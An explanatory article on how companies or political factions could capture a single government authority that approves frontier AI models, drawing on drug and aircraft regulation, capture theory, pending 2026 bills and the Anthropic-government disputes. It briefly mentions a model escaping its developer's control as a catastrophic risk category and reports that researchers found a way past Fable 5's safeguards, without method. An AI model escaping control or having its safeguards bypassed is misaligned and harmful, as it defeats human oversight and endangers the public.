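# Capture of a Single AI Approval Authority, and Safeguards Against It

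## What an approval gate is, who holds it, and what counts as capture

An approval gate is a rule or practice that bars a company from releasing a product until a public authority allows it. Governments have required such approval for medicines and aircraft for decades. Since about 2023, legislators, researchers and several heads of AI companies have proposed an approval gate for frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them.

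An approval gate held by a single authority concentrates a great deal of power. Anyone who can steer the authority's decisions can get a dangerous model approved or a safe one blocked, and either result may look to outsiders like an ordinary regulatory decision. Scholars of regulation say an agency is captured when its decisions consistently serve a narrower group rather than the public interest. Proposed safeguards include requiring several agencies to agree, letting courts review decisions, and having the authority's legal powers lapse unless the legislature renews them.

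### How approval regulation works

The usual example of an approval gate is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of new drugs. A company tests a new drug on animals and then on people, first for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers and later for safety and effect in patients. The FDA monitors the trials. The company then files a new drug application, a very large dossier of trial results and manufacturing data, and the agency approves the drug, refuses it or asks for more evidence. Selling the drug without approval is illegal. After approval, the FDA can still demand further trials, seek changes to the label or take the drug off the market.

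Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, reduce this system to two powers: the regulator makes the firm test before release, and it uses the results to decide whether to allow release. Each power strengthens the other, because a firm that cannot sell without results the regulator accepts follows the testing rules closely. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so a company with approvals still to seek wants a good reputation with the regulator, which can raise the chance of approval and shorten the wait. Carpenter and Ezell present this as an incentive to behave well, and for drugs it probably is one, but the same dependence gives anyone who controls the regulator power over the company.

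The effect of an approval gate also depends on what happens when the authority does nothing. Congress first required evidence of safety for new drugs in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a toxic antifreeze chemical killed more than 100 people. That law gave the FDA only 60 days to block an unsafe drug, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI. If the FDA did not act in that time, the drug could be sold. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking the applicant for more data, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, mostly in other countries, and in 1962 Congress lengthened the period to 180 days and required companies to show that their drugs worked.

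*Certified Safe* bases its design on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, in which the manufacturer must demonstrate that each type of plane meets every requirement on a list. In the AI version, a developer planning a training run above a large computing threshold would first need a training authorisation, covering the model's details, the timetable, the expected growth in capability and the security measures. While the regulator monitored training, the two sides would draw up the requirements for lawful release and an experiment to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments and the regulator would check them. If the model passed, the developer would receive a "deployment card" with the conditions of release and the safety duties that continue afterwards. The difficulties the paper acknowledges include writing a complete list of requirements and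 finding experiments that reliably demonstrate that a model meets them.

Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful. On their account, drug approval works because several conditions hold at once. Regulators have a definite molecule to regulate and know which firms are active, and it is hard to test or sell a drug in secret. Toxicologists know most of the possible harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate their probabilities. Frontier AI fits these conditions badly. Many parties help build and deploy a model, so it is unclear what the regulated product is, and the probability of some possible harms cannot be estimated. Where experts cannot agree on what a failed test looks like, the authority has to rely on judgment, and outsiders will struggle to tell an honest judgment from one distorted by capture.

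### Who holds the gate in December 2026

No federal law requires developers to get government approval before releasing a frontier model. The executive branch runs voluntary arrangements, which some observers already regard as approval in practice.

The first dates from June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the order gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, leads the group. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting three other officials. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose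 "trusted partners", who receive the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so they are not strictly a waiting period before public release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, this is testing without a veto. Ropes & Gray nonetheless warned that it could become closer to an obligation, because a company that stays out while its rivals take part may face informal pressure. Secrecy makes the arrangement harder to check, since a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the classified threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) goes further, saying that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

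A second layer followed on September 29, when the White House announced a "super intelligence" executive order and an accord with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Its signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, are due to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The chairs of a White House task force settled that deadline with company leaders on December 3. The accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), but in October the same task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence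 Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The government's civilian testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under the Biden administration, and it tests frontier models and develops voluntary standards. It rests on executive decisions rather than a statute, so an administration can reshape it as it likes. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a discussion draft from earlier in 2026 that would have given CAISI a statutory basis and its own funding.

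Money and staff limit CAISI too, and an authority that cannot run its own tests has to rely on tests run by others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for federal oversight, argues that a gate binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. The Institute also suggests that, with about five frontier labs, the government could do the assessments itself faster and more independently than a new market of private assessors could.

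### What three bills would let the Commerce Department do

Three bills before Congress in early December 2026 would turn parts of this into law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ over whether a developer must wait for approval or may proceed until the government objects.

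The FRONTIER Act is of the second type. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first presented it in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out how that version worked. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint, would write the detailed rules. Large developers would have to do the following:

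- publish a safety framework and comply with it;
- undergo an independent audit every year;
- register with the Under Secretary and report critical safety incidents.

The very largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private auditor. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary. The July text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), ties catastrophic risk to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

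The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and could be renewed only on a new finding. A developer that disobeyed would risk penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A White House could therefore not use such risks to pressure a developer informally. But if the Secretary were captured and declined to act, no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

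Trahan's revised bill no longer has Obernolte's formal backing. Unlike the July version, it leaves stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to the date on a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only full licensing scheme of the three. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so an unanswered application would keep the model off the market. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would leave testing to independent verification organisations.

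The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before developers used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues read these powers as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Jacobs described the blocking power more narrowly when the sponsors published an outline on November 19, calling it "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan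 AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months.

All three bills place the regulator inside a department whose head the president appoints and can dismiss.

### What counts as capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as regulation that, on paper or in practice, repeatedly serves the regulated industry at the expense of the public interest because the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which "capture" often means that an agency did something the speaker dislikes. Under the stricter definition, anyone alleging capture has to provide three things: a defensible account of what the public interest required, which others can dispute; evidence that policy shifted away from that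 benchmark and towards what the industry wanted; and evidence that the industry sought the shift and did something that could plausibly have produced it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the rules or replaced the agency. Extra safeguards therefore make sense for a weakly captured agency, because its regulation is still worth protecting, but adding a review board to a strongly captured agency may only make it look more respectable.

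In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. He read it as the company's business interests winning out. Even if he is right on every point, this is an attempt at influence, not capture, because a draft in circulation has not changed any rule or decision. The other tests for capture may be met, since a company acted, arguably with intent, and Hashim could defend a benchmark. Companies may lobby lawfully, and a regulator that never heard from them would know less about the models it judges.

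Carpenter and Moss wrote about capture by industry. Their tests also apply to political capture, in which a governing party, leader or faction uses the gate to reward, punish or control, but the benchmark is harder to set. An elected government is entitled to change policy, and a new president who orders stricter or looser review has not thereby captured the gate. A workable benchmark is the purpose that the law gives the gate. In the July FRONTIER summary, that purpose is to determine whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A decision based on the developer's political loyalties would fail that test, whether it approved or blocked the model.

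### False approvals and false refusals

An approval authority can wrongly let a model through (a false approval) or wrongly stop or delay one (a false refusal). Honest authorities make both mistakes, so a bad decision is poor evidence of capture.

Mistakes could be common even if nobody has influenced the officials. Suppose developers submit 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and the authority's test catches nine in ten dangerous models but also fails one in ten safe ones. The authority will refuse 18 models and approve one dangerous one. Nine of the refusals will be wrong, so half the refused developers will have a legitimate grievance. Making the same test stricter would catch more dangerous models but also wrongly stop more safe ones.

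Even a correct decision can look bad at the time officials make it. Kelsey's repeated requests for data delayed the thalidomide application by more than a year, and the company complained to her superiors, though the delay later made her a national hero. False approvals are also easier to discover than false refusals, because a false approval may cause visible harm, while a wrongly refused product goes unused.

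Errors that persistently favour one group would distinguish capture from ordinary mistakes. With about five frontier labs and perhaps a few dozen releases a year, there may never be enough decisions to establish such a bias by counting errors. A finding of capture would then have to rest more on evidence of contacts, drafts and threats.

Industry capture can produce either error. A developer's engineers might help the authority write its test of hacking ability and leave out the type of attack at which their next model excels. The model would then pass, which would be a false approval. The largest labs might also persuade the authority to demand many months of testing that only they can afford, so that a smaller company with a harmless model runs out of money before it can apply. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main cost of approval regulation lies in the experiments that precede the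 decision, so incumbents can get the effect of a false refusal without the authority issuing one.

Political capture can also force an approval or block one. A White House that has promised the armed forces a new model by a certain date might order Commerce to approve it over the objections of its own evaluators. An administration angry at a developer's public criticism might keep finding reasons to hold that developer's model under review. The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 would count as this second kind of political capture only if it met the tests of benchmark, shift and intent. The categories can also overlap, since a faction that blocks one company's model may be doing a favour for that company's rival.

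## How companies can capture the body that approves them

### Why a few firms can outweigh the public

An approval decision usually matters far more to the applicant than to any one member of the public, and theories of industry capture start from that imbalance. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known version in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), when many economists still assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy with votes, campaign money and jobs. According to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, companies especially want rules that keep competitors out, because they would have to share a subsidy with newcomers.

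Suppose a weaker safety rule is worth $200 million a year to each of five frontier labs and costs each of 130 million households about $8. Each lab can pay a large team of lawyers and lobbyists out of its gain, while a household would lose more than $8 worth of time finding out what the rule was.

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the argument into a model. Voters have to spend time learning how a policy affects them, and a group that knows its interests must still organise, which gets harder as the group grows and more members leave the work to others. An official who wants the largest possible majority, M, faces this sum:

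M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number who gain from the policy, f is the net probability that a gainer supports the official, and h is the net probability that a loser opposes the official. Giving the gainers more raises f, but the money comes from the losers, so h rises too. The official stops where one more dollar would lose as much support as it wins, so the industry gets less than it would choose for itself. If Peltzman is right, even a captured approval authority would sometimes refuse the firms that captured it, so an occasional refusal is poor evidence of independence.

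The early evidence for this was thin. Stigler found that American states with short railway hauls set tighter weight limits on trucks, and he inferred that railways were protecting themselves from competition. Daniel Carpenter later pointed out that states with long hauls may have fewer people, so heavy trucks endanger fewer of them. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), Posner thought the economists' version of capture theory was the most promising one available, but he saw significant weaknesses in it and in the research behind it. Within a few years Congress had deregulated airlines and trucking, which is hard to explain if those industries controlled their regulators. Environmental and consumer movements also won rules that industry opposed. The imbalance of stakes gives companies an advantage, but a visible disaster or an organised public can overcome it.

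### When an official hides what the tests found

Stigler and Peltzman explain why politicians might favour an industry, but they say less about why a regulator who has found damaging evidence would keep quiet. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modelled that choice with a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows its own costs, and the agency sometimes discovers them. The agency can show Congress what it found or pretend that it found nothing, but it cannot invent evidence. The firm is a monopoly that earns extra profit while Congress remains ignorant of its costs. The same reasoning applies to a developer whose model has failed a safety test.

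Call the firm's gain from silence S, and call the official's reward for reporting R. Passing benefits to an official is wasteful, because both sides risk prosecution and a dinner or a vague promise is worth less to the official than cash. Laffont and Tirole therefore assume that a benefit worth $1 to the official costs the firm $(1 + λ). The official hides the evidence if

S ÷ (1 + λ) > R

Suppose releasing a model on time is worth $60 million to its developer, and λ is 5, so the firm spends $6 to give the official $1 of benefit. The firm can then offer up to $10 million in benefits. If reporting the failed test would bring the official a promotion worth $200,000, the official can gain far more by staying silent. To make reporting the better choice, the government could raise the reward above $10 million, which no civil service will do, make transfers more than fifty times as expensive for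 the firm, or reduce the firm's stake in the decision below $1.2 million.

The arithmetic looks hopeless only if the official is willing to take the offer. Laffont and Tirole include an official's concern for public service in λ, which is effectively unlimited for a scrupulous person. But with stakes this large, an authority that relies only on pay and promotion to keep its staff honest has little protection.

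In the model, Congress responds by paying just enough for honest reports and by reducing what the firm can gain from concealment. This prevents bribery, but the threat of it still harms the public because the firm has less incentive to cut its costs. Laffont and Tirole therefore regard visible collusion as only a small part of the problem. For an approval gate, releasing a system in stages might similarly reduce how much is at stake in any single decision.

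Only groups that benefit from concealment have power in this model, since nobody needs to pay an honest official to tell the truth. An applicant wants to hide evidence that its AI model is dangerous. Under a licensing law, a rival might equally want to hide evidence that the AI model is safe. The weakest assumption here is that Congress is benevolent, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification because interest groups influence legislators too.

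### The channels of influence

Laffont and Tirole say that bribes are possible but uncommon. They list other ways companies can reward officials: offering them a later job, befriending them, withholding public criticism, and doing favours for elected politicians who have influence over the agency.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of these channels for AI. Kevin Wei held 17 anonymous interviews with policy experts in early 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, and the other 15 were with researchers and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of those 15 were in Europe. The team did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed the interviewees a table of possible mechanisms, invited them to add others and asked which mattered most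 at the time. Two team members independently coded the transcripts.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers and shape what they study | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select facts about models | 9 |
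| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

These numbers show how often experts thought a channel important, not how well it works. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about the companies' influence. No interviewee thought companies were then trying to shape the institutions that would regulate them. But the interviews took place before there was much to capture, and Anthropic has since circulated a bill that deals with those institutions.

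Election spending has also grown since then. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours light national rules, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The two groups oppose each other, so the industry is not spending to promote a single policy. But AI companies and their investors are funding both sides, and a legislator who expects either group to spend in the next election has a reason to listen to that group.

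A regulator can also depend on companies for its budget. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites a 2022 estimate that fees from applicants pay for about 65% of the FDA's work. The agency and the industry negotiate the fees every five years, and the FDA reports to companies on how it spent them and whether it met its deadlines. The Institute argues that this gives companies leverage. The arrangement may also speed up reviews, which patients want, but an agency that answers to applicants for its speed has reason to worry more about delays than about making the wrong decision.

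Some influence involves no exchange. The law professor James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, described "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does. They may identify with people in the industry, defer to those of higher status or trust those they know socially. Kwak's example was finance before the 2008 crisis. In AI, none of Wei's interviewees thought that regulators identified with the industry, but seven cited status as an influence. One said that executives who oppose regulation praise "the builders" as the only people who understand the technology and dismiss outside experts as outdated. Laffont and Tirole's inequality does not cover cultural capture, because an official who sincerely thinks a test result unimportant is not hiding it. It also does not cover an authority that accepts a company's tests only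 because running its own would cost too much.

The prospect of a later job can influence officials even if no one makes an offer. A company can hire a friendly regulator openly, whereas a bribe has to stay secret. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that this openness helps the company because the next regulator sees that cooperation is rewarded. Wei's interviewees disagreed about how much the prospect of such jobs already mattered. One compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

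Companies can also write the first draft of the rules. Several interviewees thought that developers' voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were setting the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to copy what it already does, since it would have to change little while its competitors would have to catch up. Officials may have good reason to accept such a draft, because the company often knows more than they do. Dependence on the applicant's knowledge also led to the best-documented recent failure of an approval authority.

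### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in March 2017. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled in some manoeuvres.

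The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has selected and managed these employees itself. It had about 1,500 of them, overseen by an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in June 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

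Early in the project, Boeing described MCAS to the FAA as a minor system that would move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees in rare high-speed manoeuvres. During flight testing in 2016, its engineers extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and it now relied on a single sensor. According to the inspector general, FAA test pilots knew of the change, but the key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a second report, in February 2021, the inspector general concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

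In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but nobody told the agency. Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to make MCAS look minor, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

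Delegation had brought Laffont and Tirole's λ, the extra cost to a company of passing benefits to its regulator, close to zero. Boeing already paid the salaries and decided the promotions of the people who checked its work, so it did not need to reward them indirectly.

Whether this was capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense is less clear. A company can deceive a regulator without capturing it, and in January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group responsible for training. Other findings come closer to capture. House investigators described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, including one over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix, yet the agency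 left the plane in service. After the second crash, it grounded the MAX later than most foreign regulators did.

Boeing had also influenced the rules. In October 2018, about three weeks before the first crash, the president signed a law with provisions that Boeing and other manufacturers had sought, which made it harder for the FAA to take back delegated work. Congress then strengthened oversight in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems and giving the FAA the power to approve each employee who acts on the agency's behalf.

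An AI authority would have an even stronger reason to delegate, since developers know their models best and release them far more often than Boeing certifies a new airliner. The 737 MAX case suggests that such an authority needs someone whose career does not depend on the applicant to report every important change made after its first review.

### Lax approval for oneself, high barriers for others

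In the 737 MAX case, Boeing gained easy approval for its own product. Stigler was at least as interested in companies that want strict rules because the rules hurt competitors. Most of Wei's interviewees feared weak regulation, and only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One of the three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run already cost a billion dollars.

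Since late 2025, critics have accused Anthropic of both. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that the company was running a "regulatory capture strategy" based on fear-mongering, and blamed it for state laws that harmed start-ups. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a further plan for federal legislation that included outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that Sacks called that plan "regulatory capture" too. The argument has some merit, since the fixed costs of audits and testing burden small developers more. A company may also sincerely want safety rules that happen to suit it.

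Amodei replied in 2025 that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies and that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, exempts those with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The heaviest duties in the July FRONTIER Act apply only to companies with revenues of at least $5 billion. A law meant to shut out start-ups would set much lower thresholds. The exemptions help less when a company is just above a threshold, and such a company may be the competitor that most worries a leading lab.

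Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers in October 2026 that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of deaths, injuries or damage above set thresholds, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The thresholds match those for catastrophic risk in the July FRONTIER Act, but under that act the Commerce Secretary issues the order, while Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a federal court. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy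 group, noted that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

Hashim also objected that evaluators would certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Even with that condition, evaluators who want to be hired again would have a reason to give favorable evaluations.

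Anthropic answered that the draft would put into law sensible proposals it had promoted openly since June. Hashim criticized the draft but said its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research were better than those in the FRONTIER Act. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise part of the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on overriding state law was "not precise enough".

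The court requirement would make false refusals rarer and false approvals more likely. A company seeking lax treatment would want that, and so would one that feared a hostile administration. Hashim thought the second motive was clear, describing Anthropic as protecting itself after being targeted by "a capricious executive branch". The text alone does not show which motive was stronger. But a protection against political capture can also favor the industry, so legislators should judge the clause by its effect on both kinds of error.

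### When large firms do better without capture

A new authority that approves models from the largest labs in weeks and takes months over everyone else's may not be captured, though many observers would say it was. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) models drug approval by an honest regulator that learns about a product from a stream of evidence and must decide when to stop waiting. Because a mistaken approval is embarrassing and hard to undo, the regulator waits longer when it is less certain. It moves faster when patients have no other treatment and press for a decision. Early entrants therefore get quicker approval than later ones, and large, familiar firms can do better than newcomers, even though the regulator doesn't care about their profits.

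The effect can be large. Suppose the authority uses the test from the earlier example, which catches nine in ten dangerous models and wrongly fails one in ten safe ones. From experience, it estimates that 2% of an established lab's models are dangerous. It knows less about a newcomer and estimates 10%. It releases a model only when the remaining risk is below 0.5%. One pass lowers the established lab's risk to about 0.2%, and the authority approves the model. The newcomer's risk after one pass is still about 1.2%, so its model must pass a second, independent test, which lowers the risk to about 0.1%. The newcomer waits twice as long, and a safe model from it has a 19% chance of failing at least one test, compared with 10% for a safe model from the established lab.

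Nobody has captured this authority, but the newcomer is still worse off, and the established lab might well lobby to keep the system as it is. If the authority's 10% estimate is wrong, the newcomer can correct it only by getting models approved.

An investigator could tell honest caution from capture by looking at what happens after release. If the authority applies one standard of risk, models that barely passed should cause trouble about equally often, whoever made them. If those from large labs cause more trouble than those from newcomers, the large labs have been getting an easier standard. There are too few frontier releases for this comparison to give quick results, although counting near misses and failed follow-up tests as well would help.

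Changes in review times could help detect capture sooner. Under Carpenter's explanation, a newcomer's reviews should get faster as it builds a good record, and a large lab should lose its advantage after hiding a failed test. It is suspicious if the large lab keeps its advantage in either case, or if a review speeds up after a donation, a job offer or a call from an executive when the authority has received no new evidence about the model.

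The strongest evidence of capture would probably come from inside the authority. In the 737 MAX case, investigators had emails, survey results and testimony from engineers whose managers had overruled them. An honest regulator of the kind Carpenter describes would have a technical reason for treating two applicants differently, and its staff would have recorded it before the decision.

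## How a political faction can capture the gate

A president or governing party can often influence an approval authority by giving its officials orders, most of which will be lawful, while a company has to persuade or reward those officials.

### Jobs, budgets and requests

Whoever appoints the authority's head can pick someone who shares the faction's aims and dismiss anyone who turns out not to. Superiors can also overrule the experts. In December 2011, the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, who had concluded that an emergency contraceptive was safe to sell without a prescription to girls of any age. No health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA before. Sebelius said the data on the youngest girls were insufficient, while critics said the White House feared an election-year fight. Congress could protect the head of an AI authority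 from dismissal only as far as the Supreme Court's ruling on removal power allows.

Budget cuts work more slowly. Suppose a review takes ten specialists six weeks. An authority with 20 specialists can finish about 17 reviews a year, or about eight if a hostile committee halves the staff. If developers still submit 17 models, about half will be waiting at the end of the year, and someone has to decide which models to review first.

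An official can also ask a company to hold a model back without issuing an order. The company then has no order to challenge in court, and often there is no document. A developer with another model due in a few months has little to gain by refusing, even if it has the legal right to.

### Threats from outside the gate

A faction doesn't need to control the approval authority if it can threaten a developer with some other power. The clearest recent example is the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts.

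Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In fall 2025 the Defense Department told the company to remove its limits on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the limits.

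Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told the Pentagon's contractors to end all commercial activity with it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The government later offered as its rationale a single four-page memorandum, which officials had written after two of the three challenged actions. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", yet the department kept negotiating for a contract with the company.

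The government did have a security argument. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation, which left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. The California court found unlawful retaliation in August, but in September the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion under another statute.

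Whichever court is right, every developer could see that a competitor had lost all its federal business within three days because of a dispute over contract terms. Developers will remember that when an official asks them to delay a release. No safeguard built into the approval authority would remove the threat of losing federal business.

### Why vague criteria hide favours and punishments

Suppose a law blocks any model that solves more than 60 of 100 hacking tasks with its safeguards switched on. If the authority blocks a model that solved 55, anyone who knows the score can see that something is wrong. If the law instead blocks models that raise "national security concerns", the authority can defend the same decision, and a critic has to look for patterns across many decisions.

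A pattern of biased decisions takes a long time to become convincing. Say the authority reviews 20 models in a year and delays seven of them. One lab has criticised the president, and the authority delays three of its four models. Even if officials had picked the seven at random, they would have delayed at least three of that lab's four about one time in ten. The lab has reason to be suspicious, but it has not proved anything. Favours are even harder to detect, because a lab that gets a quick approval will not complain and its rivals do not know what the reviewers saw.

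Officials can have honest reasons for keeping criteria vague or secret. Developers have an incentive to train models that score just below a published threshold, and attackers could learn from published hacking tests. The executive order of June 2, 2026 calls for a classified benchmark for reasons like these. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell when an official has ignored a test result.

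### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

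On Thursday evening, June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained "national security threat."

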